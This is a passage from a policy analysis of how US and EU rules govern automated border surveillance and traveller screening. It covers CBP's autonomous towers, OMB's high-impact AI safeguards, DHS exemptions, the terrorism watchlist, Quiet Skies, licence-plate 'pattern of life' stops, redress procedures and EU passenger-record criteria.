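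Recording overrides is easy, but the count doesn't show whether operators are checking alerts. If they dismiss 3 per cent, the software may be excellent or they may be approving everything. A supervisor can test this by planting 100 false alerts. Operators who dismiss 90 of them are checking, while those who dismiss only ten are not. The log should also show the reason for each decision and how long it took, and an auditor should look for the selective pattern that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found. Operators should also have to give reasons for accepting some alerts, so that agreeing with the software isn't a way to avoid paperwork.

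EU law requires providers of high-risk systems to help operators stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is the least tested of these remedies, though, and an agency can't tell whether it has worked without data on outcomes. The Border Patrol doesn't have enough of this data. In 2019 GAO recommended that the Border Patrol develop measures of how well it secures the northern border between official crossings, and MacLeod reported that the Border Patrol expects to start using them in fiscal year 2027.

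## US rules that require autonomy and US rules that require oversight

CBP's border towers come under two sets of federal rules. Congress has made some of CBP's funding conditional on buying towers that can work without continuous human control. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires agencies to test AI, train its operators and provide human oversight, but only when the AI's output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety.

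### How Congress defined "autonomous"

The U.S. Congress's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025), part of the July 2025 budget law, gave CBP $6.168 billion for border technology and screening, to spend by the end of September 2029. CBP may not use this money to buy or deploy towers along the southwest or northern border unless it has tested them and accepted that they "deliver autonomous capabilities".

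The restriction does not apply to CBP's ordinary annual budget or to the coasts, although the same section funds surveillance technology there and CBP's planned new towers are for coastal and maritime areas. On a literal reading, CBP could spend the section's money on a hand-steered tower in coastal Florida, but it plans to make the coastal towers autonomous.

Congress defined an autonomous system in one sentence, which leaves CBP much to decide. The system must apply "artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, or other algorithms". The phrase "other algorithms" covers almost any software, including a simple rule that flags anything above a certain size and speed.

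The system must use these methods to "accurately detect, identify, classify, and track" what its sensors pick up. "Identify" could mean recognising a kind of thing or a particular person. CBP has accepted towers from Anduril, which says its software does not identify individuals, so CBP evidently uses the first meaning. Congress set no numerical standard for "accurately", so a tower that finds only 60 people out of 100 could qualify if CBP sets the standard low enough. CBP can also choose whether to count missed detections, false positives or both.

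Congress did not define "items of interest", the term for what must be found. CBP already uses it for people, vehicles and animals, and could add boats or people carrying backpacks without further approval from Congress.

The system must work "in real time", which rules out software that only searches old recordings. It must also be able to adjust its own operation without staff actively taking part and without "continuous human command or control". Congress did not define these "operational adjustments" either. They most naturally include turning a camera, zooming in or passing a moving target to the next tower. Including the dispatch of a patrol would be a stretch, because the patrol is not part of the tower. A tower still qualifies if an operator checks every alert or sometimes takes over the camera, since the definition concerns what the system can do alone.

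Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires a minimum of human judgment for weapons, while section 90004 requires a minimum of autonomy for border towers. There is a practical case for requiring autonomy, because the Border Patrol is short of people to watch its cameras and every hand-steered tower adds to their work.

### What it takes to pass the autonomy test

Only Anduril qualified when the law took effect, a CBP spokesperson confirmed to The Intercept for *Trump's Big Beautiful Gift to Anduril* (July 2025). Dave Maass of EFF told the outlet that the wording appeared to give the company an exclusive licence. Elbit and General Dynamics, which had built most of the older towers, could not sell new towers under section 90004 until CBP had accepted theirs.

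The monopoly lasted nine months at most. At a budget hearing in April 2026, CBP's commissioner, Rodney Scott, said that four vendors had passed "the autonomy test" and that a second round would follow in a month or two, according to FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border*. DHS had already awarded Anduril more than $360 million for towers in December 2025. The administration's 2027 budget request included $96.6 million for the programme, with 95 more towers to be built that year.

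Scott said third-party validators and Border Patrol agents take part in the testing. CBP does not appear to have published the criteria for passing. Intelligence Community News's *GDIT’s autonomous surveillance towers attain CBP certification* explains the April certification by repeating the definition in the law. Outsiders therefore know which functions the towers must perform, but not at what distance, in what weather or with how many errors. These details matter a great deal for a tower that can track an object at a much greater distance than it can help agents classify it. They would also show whether CBP tested for the failure its agents have described, in which software mistook groups of people for cattle.

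The autonomy test is separate from the tests that DHS normally requires of a large purchase. The programme has three key measures, which predate the law by more than three years and do not include autonomy. GAO found that CBP had not begun testing future deployments against these measures. Its findings mostly describe the programme at the end of September 2025, so the tests may have started since. A vendor can thus qualify for section 90004 money before anyone has shown that the new towers meet the programme's targets in the field.

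CBP officials said the programme lacked approved goals, known as a baseline, because its budget fluctuated and CBP was instructed to buy particular autonomous towers. They proposed a simpler baseline that would fix the total number of towers and the completion date, let CBP vary the type and pace as money allowed, and omit the usual analysis of whether the programme is affordable. GAO noted that DHS policy did not yet require a baseline at the programme's stage. That is odd for a programme with hundreds of towers standing, though it inherited many of them from older programmes.

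### When oversight becomes compulsory

OMB set out its rules on AI in memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). The memo replaced one from the Biden administration and is mostly about adopting AI faster. But it kept compulsory safeguards for "high-impact" AI, a category that replaced the earlier "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" ones. AI is high-impact if an agency uses its output as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil liberties, privacy, or health and safety.

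Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in the real world. If the vendor will not share its code, the agency must test the system another way, such as by running its own examples through it. The agency must also write an impact assessment and have it checked by someone in the agency who did not work on the system. Afterwards, it must monitor the system, train operators on that product and provide suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision should get a prompt human review and a chance to appeal.

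Several of these duties have limits. Agencies must provide a fail-safe only "when practicable" and an appeal only "when appropriate". Small, short pilots are exempt. A department's chief AI officer can waive a duty that would seriously impede critical operations, but the department must publish a summary of the reasons. DHS has described its waiver procedure but has not said whether it has granted any waivers, according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025).

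An impact assessment alone would be an improvement for the towers, because it has to cover privacy. The Intercept reports that GAO found protections missing from CBP's tower policy, including a rule that DHS should collect only personal information "directly relevant and necessary" to its purpose. A camera that records whoever walks past does not easily fit that rule, and an assessment would require CBP to explain how it intends to comply.

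OMB listed uses of AI that agencies should presume to be high-impact. In law enforcement, these include tracking people's physical location, tracking private vehicles over time in public spaces, and detecting weapons. The towers track people and vehicles, and a General Dynamics executive has described software that recognises a person with a long rifle. But the presumption covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, and an agency can set it aside by documenting why a use does not meet the definition of high-impact. Whether the towers count as high-impact therefore depends on what "a principal basis" means.

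### ELITE and the "principal basis" test

Neither OMB nor DHS has publicly explained the phrase "a principal basis", according to *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, Just Security's analysis of DHS's 2024 inventory of its AI uses. Just Security argues that the word "a" means the basis need only be an important factor in a decision, not the main one. DHS at first presumed that all its immigration-related AI affected people's rights, but it dropped that label from many systems after adopting a narrower reading. It exempted the border towers' classification software, for example, reasoning that an agent reviews the output.

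M-25-21 weakens that reasoning without excluding it. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so having a reviewer does not by itself rule that out. But each department judges how much the output contributes to the decision, and can still argue that the reviewer really decides.

DHS made a similar argument about ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), a tool that the software company Palantir supplies to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people inside the country. ELITE uses generative AI to extract information from records such as warrants and criminal histories. DHS's January 2026 inventory listed it as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the stated reason was that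 ELITE outputs only "normalized address data" (addresses in a standard format), which does not serve as a principal basis for any significant decision.

Reporting on how ICE uses the tool gives a different impression. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* describes a map that officers can fill with potential deportation targets, a dossier on each person, and a "confidence score" for their address. According to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, ICE uses the tool to find places where many people it might detain could be living. This account is based on internal material and an official's testimony. The advocacy group Just Futures Law has sued ICE for records about its use of Palantir's tools.

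DHS has a reasonable defence. OMB's safeguards apply only to the parts of a system that use AI. If the AI in ELITE only copies addresses out of documents, and ordinary software draws the map, the AI's contribution is clerical. An officer also chooses where to go.

The defence is weak because the officer chooses among addresses that the software supplied. A wrong address could send armed officers to the wrong family's door, and a cluster of addresses can determine which neighbourhood they visit. A better way to apply the "principal basis" test is to ask what would have happened without the output. If no patrol would have left without a tower's alert, the alert is a principal basis for the patrol, even though an operator looked at it first. The EU's highest court has taken a similar view, holding that a score can itself be a decision when its recipients rely on it heavily.

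On this reading, a telephone tip would also count as a principal basis, as would the output of many ordinary programs. But the output must also have a significant effect on somebody, so most office software would fall outside the category. For the remaining tools, the department would have to run tests, train its staff and write an assessment, which is not a heavy burden for a system used to send officers after people.

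DHS has used the exemption often. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, counted 238 AI uses in the January inventory. DHS accepted 55 as high-impact and exempted 49 others that it should have presumed to be high-impact. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that the inventory lists 86 law enforcement uses, 35 of them high-impact.

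### The towers' missing classification

The 2024 exemption is the last decision about the towers that press coverage describes. FedScoop and Hendrix do not mention the towers in their accounts of the January 2026 inventory, and neither does FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), which covers the July revision. It is therefore uncertain whether DHS reconsidered the towers when it moved to the high-impact category.

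In the same inventory, DHS classed as high-impact a Coast Guard camera tool, FLIR 280 HD, that detects people in distress in the water. It had retired the tool by July 2026. Software that looks for a drowning person affects safety because somebody may die if it fails. The same is true of software that looks for people crossing a desert in summer, even if CBP's towers are there to catch people and not to rescue them.

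An AI system can be classed as high-impact and used before its safeguards are in place. Officers have used Mobile Fortify, an app that checks faces and fingerprints against government records, since May 2025. DHS classed it as high-impact, but in January 2026 ICE had not finished the impact assessment, provided a fail-safe or set up a way to appeal, FedScoop reported. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to complete these steps or stop using the AI. DHS published its updated inventory in July, with most of the missing sections filled in. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, questioned what had happened to the incomplete systems in the months between.

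In the July revision, CBP also downgraded a mobile identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot" status, which exempts it from most duties, although DHS had said the tool became operational in September 2025. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, said that when DHS decides a system is less risky, "the file gets thinner". Outsiders most need the reasons when a system is exempted, because nobody will be checking it afterwards.

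### The ban on AI as the sole basis for enforcement

In January 2025, days before the change of president, DHS issued a stricter-sounding rule of its own, Directive 139-08 on the use and purchase of AI. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* reports that staff may not rely on AI output as the sole basis for law enforcement actions. CDO Magazine reports that these include arrests, searches, seizures and citations.

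"Sole basis" is a much easier standard for an agency to meet than "a principal basis". An agent who follows up a tower's alert will see the person and ask questions before making an arrest, so the alert is rarely the only reason for the arrest. The alert may well be the only reason the agent went there, but sending a patrol is not on the list. The directive also bans "indiscriminate, or large-scale monitoring", but only when the monitoring is "unlawful or improper", which adds little to existing law.

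It is unclear whether Directive 139-08 is still in force. No repeal has come to light, but the new administration has rewritten much of the federal AI policy it inherited. The answer matters less for border staff because CBP issued its own directive, *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Artificial Intelligence Use and Reporting* (2025), in September 2025. Fast Company's *Here are Custom and Border Protection's rules for using AI* reports that this directive repeats the ban on AI as a sole basis for enforcement but contains several workarounds. The directive also includes a procedure for deciding which systems are high-impact, which CBP could apply to its towers.

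### Whether the rules conflict

On paper, section 90004 and M-25-21 are compatible because they govern different steps. Section 90004 covers what a tower must be able to do by itself, mostly the work before an alert. M-25-21 covers how an agency tests a system, prepares the people who use it and corrects its mistakes. A tower can turn its own camera while CBP carries out those duties. If the two directly conflicted, the statute would prevail, since OMB cannot overrule Congress.

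The two sets of rules would come closest to clashing if the towers were high-impact and failed to meet the safeguards, because CBP would then have to switch off the software. Section 90004 restricts buying and deploying towers but does not address those CBP has already accepted and installed, so agents could probably go back to steering those cameras by hand, though CBP might not have enough agents to do so.

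DHS relies on a different feature of the same tower under each set of rules. CBP has to certify that the tower can search without people before it can spend the section 90004 money. DHS has also pointed out that a person reviews what the search finds, to keep the tower free of compulsory safeguards. Both can be true, but the more of the search a tower does alone, the less evidence the reviewer has for judging its findings. The autonomy that qualifies a tower for the money is therefore a reason to treat its output as a principal basis for the actions that follow.

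CBP could use the word "accurately" to bring the two sets of rules together. It has to decide how accurate a tower must be before it can sensibly accept one, so the autonomy test could also serve as the testing that OMB requires for high-impact AI. The test would have to include groups of people, people lying down and people at the edge of the tower's range. OMB also encourages agencies to check that vendors have not trained their software on the test material, which is a risk if companies can take the same test twice.

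### Who decides, who can reverse and who signs

Congress did not define "items of interest", so CBP must have chosen the categories itself in order to run a test. Whatever the testers placed in front of the towers became the working definition for every vendor that wanted to pass. Publishing the exact distances and conditions of the test might help smugglers avoid detection. Publishing the list of categories and the overall error rates would reveal much less, and would tell residents what the towers are meant to detect.

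**Could a person understand and reverse an output before it took effect?** Neither set of rules gives an operator a minimum time to consider an alert or a second source to check it against. The appeals OMB requires are better suited to someone who has lost a benefit than to someone a patrol has already stopped. M-25-21 is more useful on missed detections because its account of AI risk includes cases in which a system "silently declines to take an action". A tower that misclassifies a group of people as cattle fits that description. But the duty to monitor for such failures applies only to high-impact uses.

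The official who accepts the risk of a high-impact system must sign its impact assessment after seeing the independent reviewer's comments. This comes close to meeting Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, since a named person would know the system's limits and take responsibility for using it anyway. Under section 90004, by contrast, only the agency as a whole has to accept a tower.

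DHS's chief AI officer could bring the towers under the signature rule without a change in the law, because the Executive Office of the President lets that officer revisit a classification at any time. In 2025 the post was held by Antoine McCord, the department's chief information officer, who had previously worked for Anduril, according to FedScoop. That does not show that he has favoured the company, but it is a good reason for DHS to publish its classification of the towers and the reasons for it.

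## US watchlists and rules that flag travellers automatically

Border towers produce alerts about unidentified people, but US agencies also run detection systems on records of people they can already identify, such as airline bookings and number plates. Officials put people on the federal terrorism watchlist by name. Two airport programmes, Silent Partner and Quiet Skies, automatically listed travellers who matched rules that analysts had written in advance. Border Patrol software flags cars whose journeys seem unusual, and agents pass some of the results to local police. These programmes differ in how early an official considers the individual and how much that individual can find out.

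### Nomination to the terrorism watchlist

The watchlist, officially the Terrorist Screening Dataset, is the government's consolidated list of known or suspected terrorists. The executive branch created it, and an FBI-administered centre maintains it. Most entries begin when a federal law enforcement agency nominates somebody. The agency needs "articulable intelligence or information" that creates a reasonable suspicion that the person has engaged, is engaging or intends to engage in terrorism or related activity. In American law, police can stop somebody briefly in the street on reasonable suspicion, but they need stronger evidence to make an arrest.

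According to *Anas Elhady v. Charles Kable, IV* (2021), a decision of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, staff at the centre then review the nomination and may consider the person's travel history, associates, financial transactions, and ethnic or religious affiliation. They receive about 113,000 nominations a year and accept about 99 per cent.

That rate could mean that agencies nominate carefully, or that reviewers rarely have grounds to disagree with the agency that holds the intelligence. The centre could test which is true by planting a few weak nominations among the real ones, as airports plant pictures of guns in X-ray images.

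The consequences depend on which part of the list a person is on. People on the No Fly List may not board flights to, from, within or over the United States. To put someone on it, the centre must also find that the person poses a threat to an aircraft, the country or its interests abroad, or is capable of carrying out a violent attack. People on the Selectee List may fly after a more thorough search. So may people on the Expanded Selectee List, which covers everyone else whose entry includes a full name and date of birth.

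A human therefore considers each case before the person is listed, which does not happen at that stage in the other two programmes. But CBP officers, local police, some foreign governments and some private companies receive only the details needed to identify the person, not the reasons for the listing. An officer who later meets a traveller can check whether they are the person on the list, but cannot judge whether that person belongs there.

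Saadiq Long, an American air force veteran and truck driver, alleges that this led Oklahoma City police to stop him five times between November 2022 and January 2023. According to the Fourth Circuit's *Long v. Bondi* (2025), the police department agreed in February 2023 not to stop anyone solely because of a watchlist entry.

According to the court record in *Elhady*, the watchlist contained 1,160,000 people, about 4,600 of them US citizens. Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* reports that in January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, found more than a million people on the list, including approximately 6,000 Americans. The board recommended several ways to improve the list's integrity, while Just Security argued for a major overhaul.

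The centre reviews the entries of citizens and permanent residents twice a year, and the nominating agencies check them annually. The Fourth Circuit described general audits of the data but no regular schedule for reviewing other people's entries. Foreigners make up more than 99 per cent of the list by either count and are the least able to complain to a member of Congress or an American court.

### Silent Partner and Quiet Skies

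A watchlist can flag only people who are already on it. On 25 December 2009, a man who was not on the US watchlist tried to set off explosives hidden in his underwear on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport checkpoints, responded in 2010 with screening rules to flag travellers who were not already known or suspected terrorists. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) gives the example of a rule for passengers in a specific age range on flights from a particular country.

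Analysts in TSA's intelligence office read threat reports and chose the traits or travel patterns a rule should look for. They worked with CBP to enter the rule in the Automated Targeting System, CBP's software for comparing travellers' details with law enforcement and intelligence records. Using data CBP already collected, such as citizenship, address and the country that issued the passport, the system returned the passengers on US-bound flights who matched the rule. TSA removed those it had recently searched under the same rule and put the rest on the Silent Partner List. Another TSA system, Secure Flight, then marked them for a pat-down and a search of their bags, electronics and shoes.

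Quiet Skies was the part of Silent Partner that covered travellers after they landed. If a traveller matched one of its rules, TSA also searched them for later domestic and outbound flights, until a set time or number of flights had passed. From March 2018, TSA sent air marshals on as many of these flights as possible to observe the passengers.

Nobody had to decide that a particular traveller deserved to be searched or watched. The first person to deal with them was usually a checkpoint officer instructed to search them, followed perhaps by a marshal instructed to watch them. Neither had written the rule or could take the traveller off the list on the spot. GAO noted that TSA had not determined that the people on these lists were high risk.

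A software fault in an update to Secure Flight kept 808 people on the Quiet Skies List after their time was up, so TSA kept searching them. Officials found the fault by monitoring the size of the list and the number of rule matches, not by noticing any individual's case, and fixed it within ten days of finding it.

TSA exercised human control over the rules, but often late. Its standard procedure required a memo explaining the threat and the intelligence behind a change. The agency's lawyers, the head of its intelligence office and then a senior leader had to approve it before the rule took effect. In an emergency, the head of intelligence could order the change at once and leave the memo until later. Officials told GAO that there had been about one emergency in three years, but estimated that 90 per cent of rule changes had taken effect on verbal approval, with the memo to follow. TSA did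 not record which procedure it had used for each change.

TSA's intelligence office reviewed the rules every quarter with legal, privacy and civil rights staff from TSA and DHS, and later reviews caught some bad rules. One participant questioned why a certain travel pattern counted as high risk, and the analysts rechecked the intelligence and revised the rule. In 2019 they withdrew another rule because the intelligence behind it was out of date. People who understood the category made these corrections, but only after the rules had taken effect, and so possibly after searches of people who should never have matched.

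The DHS inspector general, the department's internal auditor, was more critical in 2020. According to HSToday, the inspector general found that TSA had set no goals or measures to show whether Quiet Skies worked, had not always followed its own guidance for the programme, and had no central office to make sure its various parts managed it properly. GAO had found that the quarterly meetings took place, but it examined documents for only a few months of them, so the two findings don't conflict. TSA's intelligence staff wrote the rules, CBP's software ran them, Secure Flight marked the passengers and air marshals watched them. Without a central office, nobody was accountable for the programme beyond their own step.

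TSA had tested effectiveness in only one way, by counting how many Quiet Skies passengers were later added to the watchlist. The test left out about 93 per cent of the rules, because most belonged only to Silent Partner. TSA also had no equivalent figure for passengers who had matched no rule, so the count could not show whether the rules did better than chance. GAO suggested using the results of the searches and the marshals' reports. CBP already had an analyst who reviewed inspection results daily for its own targeting rules.

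On 5 June 2025, Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, announced the end of Quiet Skies. According to the Washington Examiner, she said it cost about $200 million a year and had never stopped a terrorist attack. Attacks on aircraft are so rare that even a useful programme might never stop one, so this is a poor measure of its value. However, TSA had no convincing measure of its own after 13 years.

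HSToday reports that TSA's intelligence work on Quiet Skies cost only about $1.2 million over roughly six years to 2018, so most of the later spending presumably went on air marshals. Because the rules themselves were cheap, something like them would be easy to bring back. It is unclear whether Silent Partner, which had most of the rules, ended at the same time as Quiet Skies.

Noem also called Quiet Skies a "political rolodex" for the Biden administration. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, accused her of lying about that in *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (2025), published by the committee's Democrats. The best-known case was Tulsi Gabbard, a former Democratic congresswoman who later became director of national intelligence. Her listing became public through an air marshals' association, and Senator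 Grassley's office cited the association director's account in a letter asking TSA for answers.

An itinerary alone can trigger a screening rule, so a match does not show that anyone chose Gabbard. An official could in principle, though, write a rule so narrow that it fits one person. Requiring a written reason, approved before the rule runs, would help guard against this, but TSA mostly did not do so when GAO examined it. The House Oversight Committee (2025) asked for more documents on the programme after it ended.

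### Number plates and "suspicious" journeys

The Border Patrol applies the same idea to cars on roads far from any border. Tau and Burke (2025) described the programme for the Associated Press in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, after interviewing eight former officials and reviewing thousands of pages of records.

Roadside cameras photograph number plates, and software turns each picture into a plate number and a location. Over time these sightings show where a car usually goes, which agents call its "pattern of life". An algorithm flags an unusual pattern for an agent to inspect. If the agent also finds it suspicious, they may ask local police to stop the car. The officer then looks for a traffic offence to justify the stop, such as speeding or an air freshener that blocks the view. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops because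 they hide the federal tip.

The Border Patrol itself defined what counts as suspicious travel. Reasons for suspicion have included driving on backcountry roads, using a rental car and making a short trip to the border region, all of which are also ordinary. Tau and Burke could not find out how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route.

Here, unlike in Quiet Skies, an agent normally reviews the individual case before anything happens to the person. Alek Schott's case suggests that this review can achieve little. In 2022, Schott drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, stayed overnight in a hotel about 80 miles from the border, and went to a business meeting with a female colleague. Federal agents knew about the journey, the hotel and the colleague, but could not tell from this information that the meeting was about business. At their request, sheriff's deputies near San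 Antonio pulled Schott over, held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing.

In February 2025, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. He was taking parcels from South Carolina to the Mexican border, and the Border Patrol had asked for the stop. The search found no contraband, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges and dropped their attempt to seize the money and the vehicle. The employer estimated that he spent about $20,000 in legal fees to clear Gutierrez Lugo's name and recover the trailer.

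Accounts of the programme's accuracy differ widely. A former agent in California said that once he had learned which patterns to look for, 85 per cent of the cars he picked out contained contraband. A former official in another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. The deputy who stopped Schott said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which Schott's lawyers took to mean that most of his department's searches find nothing suspicious. All three could be right about their own area. The Border Patrol could find out how accurate the programme is by recording the result of every stop it asks for, including those that find nothing.

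Responsibility is split between the agent who chooses a car and the officer who stops it, which protects both of them but not the driver. Reports of the stops often omit the link between the two. The deputy in Schott's case testified that he writes "subsequent to prior knowledge" when a stop began with another agency's tip. Former officials said the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges in some cases rather than reveal where its hidden licence plate readers were.

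American law makes these stops hard to challenge. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that a genuine traffic offence justifies a stop whatever the officer's real motive. In 2015 it ruled that police may not prolong a stop beyond its original purpose without reasonable suspicion of another offence. The 2015 ruling helps a driver whom police held for an hour if a court decides that an unusual journey is not enough for reasonable suspicion. Schott's lawsuit was still pending in November 2025. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told the Associated Press that courts have begun to recognise that surveillance of everyone, everywhere, might be unconstitutional.

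CBP replied that the programme operates under "a stringent, multi-layered policy framework" and declined to discuss how it works. In a 2017 policy document, the agency said it would remove hidden cameras once an investigation ended. Tau and Burke's photographer visited more than two dozen sites in Arizona named in permit applications and found most of the hidden equipment still there. Senator Markey's office (2025) published a letter to the agency objecting to the concealed cameras and the pretexts for stops. The programme may also qualify for the government's "high-impact" AI safeguards, because it tracks private vehicles.

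### Finding out and objecting

Travellers who think the government has wrongly identified them as a threat can write to the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which exists because Congress demanded a way to appeal. It receives about 15,000 completed inquiries a year, and 98 per cent have no connection to anybody on the watchlist. Officials reconsider the evidence for the remaining 300 or so. The traveller receives a letter with the result, which normally does not reveal whether they were ever on the list.

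US citizens and permanent residents on the No Fly List have a better procedure than people on the Selectee List, who are given nothing specific to dispute. If an airline has refused to board them and the centre confirms that they belong on the list, DHS TRIP tells them so. They can ask which criterion they met and request an unclassified summary of the evidence, as far as security allows, and they can send a reply. The TSA administrator then decides whether they stay on the list, and they can appeal to a federal court. Long's summary mentioned his arrest in Turkey near the Syrian border and training that might make him a threat.

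DHS TRIP is poorly suited to complaints about screening rules. It corrects errors, such as confusing a traveller with somebody of the same name, but a person who matches a rule on age and route usually has no factual error to correct and probably doesn't know that the rule exists. Quiet Skies lists also expired automatically, perhaps before DHS TRIP replied. Since 2018 the law has given DHS TRIP a part in TSA's rule reviews, but in August 2019 its officials were still working out what that part was. The arrangement is sensible because it lets complaints reach the people who write the rules. Drivers whom police stop on a highway have less recourse, because DHS TRIP handles problems at airports and ports of entry.

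Court challenges to the watchlist have had mixed results. In *Elhady*, 23 people who believed they were on the list argued that its lack of safeguards denied them due process. In 2019 a district court agreed that US citizens on the list had no adequate chance to challenge their status, as Lawfare reported. The Fourth Circuit reversed that decision in March 2021.

The appeals court held that delays at airports and borders did not deprive the plaintiffs of a liberty that the Constitution protects, which a due process claim requires. Most of the airport delays were around an hour or less. The plaintiffs also had not shown a legal injury to their reputations, since the government had not publicly disclosed whether they were listed. Some had suffered much worse, and Elhady said that border officers had handcuffed him and held him in a cold room until he passed out. But the plaintiffs had challenged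 the whole programme rather than particular incidents, so the court declined to judge it by the worst ones. It left room for individual lawsuits and said that any wholesale reform was up to Congress and the president. Halliday and Hanna (2021) note in *Case Summary* that two other appeals courts had already upheld such watchlists.

However, an individual lawsuit about a night in a cold room concerns the conduct of the officers there, and it may bring compensation without anyone examining whether the plaintiff belonged on the list. *Elhady Reversed*, a law review essay, criticises the courts for routinely putting the government's interest in secrecy above the harm to plaintiffs. In its decision, the court also said little about the No Fly List, since it assumed that none of the plaintiffs was on it.

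*FBI v. Fikre*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in March 2024, concerned the No Fly List. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, said that FBI agents in Sudan had offered to help get him off the list if he would inform on members of his mosque in Oregon. He refused and sued. The government took him off the list in 2016 and later declared that it would not put him back "based on the currently available information". It argued that his case was therefore moot.

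The justices disagreed with the government. A defendant who stops a practice during a lawsuit has to show that it will not resume, and the declaration did not show this. The government had not said that it would treat Fikre differently if he visited the same mosque or travelled to the same country again. The ruling stopped the government from ending such cases simply by removing a name from the list, but it did not decide whether Fikre's listing was unlawful or whether the government must reveal its reasons.

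Long sued in 2015, and his No Fly List claims were dismissed as moot in 2022 after the government removed him from the list. The Fourth Circuit revived them in August 2025 because of *Fikre*. It also let him challenge his place on the wider watchlist, since TSA had provisionally refused him credentials he needed for his work as a truck driver. This was the kind of concrete injury that the *Elhady* plaintiffs had struggled to show. Ten years after he sued, no court had ruled on whether Long should have been on either list.

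### The case for secrecy and speed

The government's strongest argument for secrecy is that, if it answered every inquiry honestly, a terrorist group could have each member ask whether they were listed and then send those who were not. If the government refused to answer only when someone was listed, the refusal would reveal the listing. The Fourth Circuit accepted this argument, as well as the concern that suspects who learn they are listed may destroy evidence. Random searches help keep listings secret, since most passengers whom TSA picks for a thorough search are not on the watchlist.

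This argument is stronger for keeping individual listings secret than for keeping the standards secret. The government already publishes its reasonable-suspicion standard without apparent harm. Screening rules are a harder case, because someone who knew the exact age range and route could avoid matching them. For plate readers, CBP told Texas officials that releasing records would help people avoid detection. That may be true of camera locations, but an outline of what counts as suspicious, with the share of stops that find nothing, would give smugglers little they could not guess.

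Speed is a better argument for rules than for watchlists, because a watchlist nomination needs a name and intelligence about a threat may point only to a region. In that case, TSA may want a rule in force before the next flight leaves, and its officials said that writing the memo afterwards let them respond faster. Urgency can explain a few days' delay in the paperwork for a few rules, but not why nine out of ten changes skipped prior written review when officials counted only one emergency in three years. GAO recommended clear criteria for emergencies and a record of which procedure TSA used each time, and DHS agreed.

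If travellers cannot see the evidence, someone independent with a security clearance has to review it for them. A judge can do this for one person at a time. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could do it for a whole programme, as it did with the watchlist in January 2025, but the removal of members that year left it with only one. In April 2026, Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) said that a report by the board's staff had largely praised another disputed surveillance power, and that civil liberties groups questioned the report's validity.

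## EU screening of air passengers and visa-free travellers

Police in the European Union also write rules that flag air travellers who were not previously under suspicion. TSA analysts usually wrote down their reasons for a Quiet Skies rule after it had taken effect. In the EU, a court judgment governs who may set such rules and what must happen before anyone acts on a match. The judgment, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), interprets the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, a 2016 law that requires airlines to hand over booking data.

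### Booking data, databases and criteria

A passenger name record is the file behind an airline booking. It can contain the route, dates, phone number, travel agent, means of payment, seat and baggage, depending on what the passenger told the airline, and nobody verifies it. Airlines send it 48 to 24 hours before departure to a Passenger Information Unit, the office in each member state that analyses the data. The directive covers every flight into or out of the EU. According to Thönnes (2021), a researcher in public law, almost all member states had extended it to flights between EU countries.

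The unit's software compares each record with databases of people and objects that the police are already looking for, such as the Schengen Information System, which European countries share, and Interpol's list of stolen and lost travel documents. These databases work like watchlists. The software may confuse two people with the same name, but an official had a reason for entering the person in the database.

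The software can also compare records with "pre-determined criteria", the directive's term for screening rules, to find offenders the police do not yet know about. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of the directive's early years, gives the example of passengers who paid cash for a last-minute ticket on a route common in drug smuggling. Other rules flag routes that are longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, or luggage that does not suit the length of the trip.

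Staff at the units write the criteria together with police and other authorities, drawing on past investigations. Some states document how they designed each rule and test it on old passenger data before using it, and in many units the data protection officer takes part. Since January 2020 Europol, the EU's police agency, has circulated patterns that national units can turn into rules. The law allows units to search only for terrorism and for publicly listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The behaviour that officials treat as a sign of these offences is secret.

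### What the Court of Justice required

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged Belgium's PNR law, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In June 2022 the Court of Justice described the scheme as a surveillance regime that is "continuous, untargeted and systematic" (CJEU 2022). It upheld the PNR directive, but only on a narrow reading that binds every member state.

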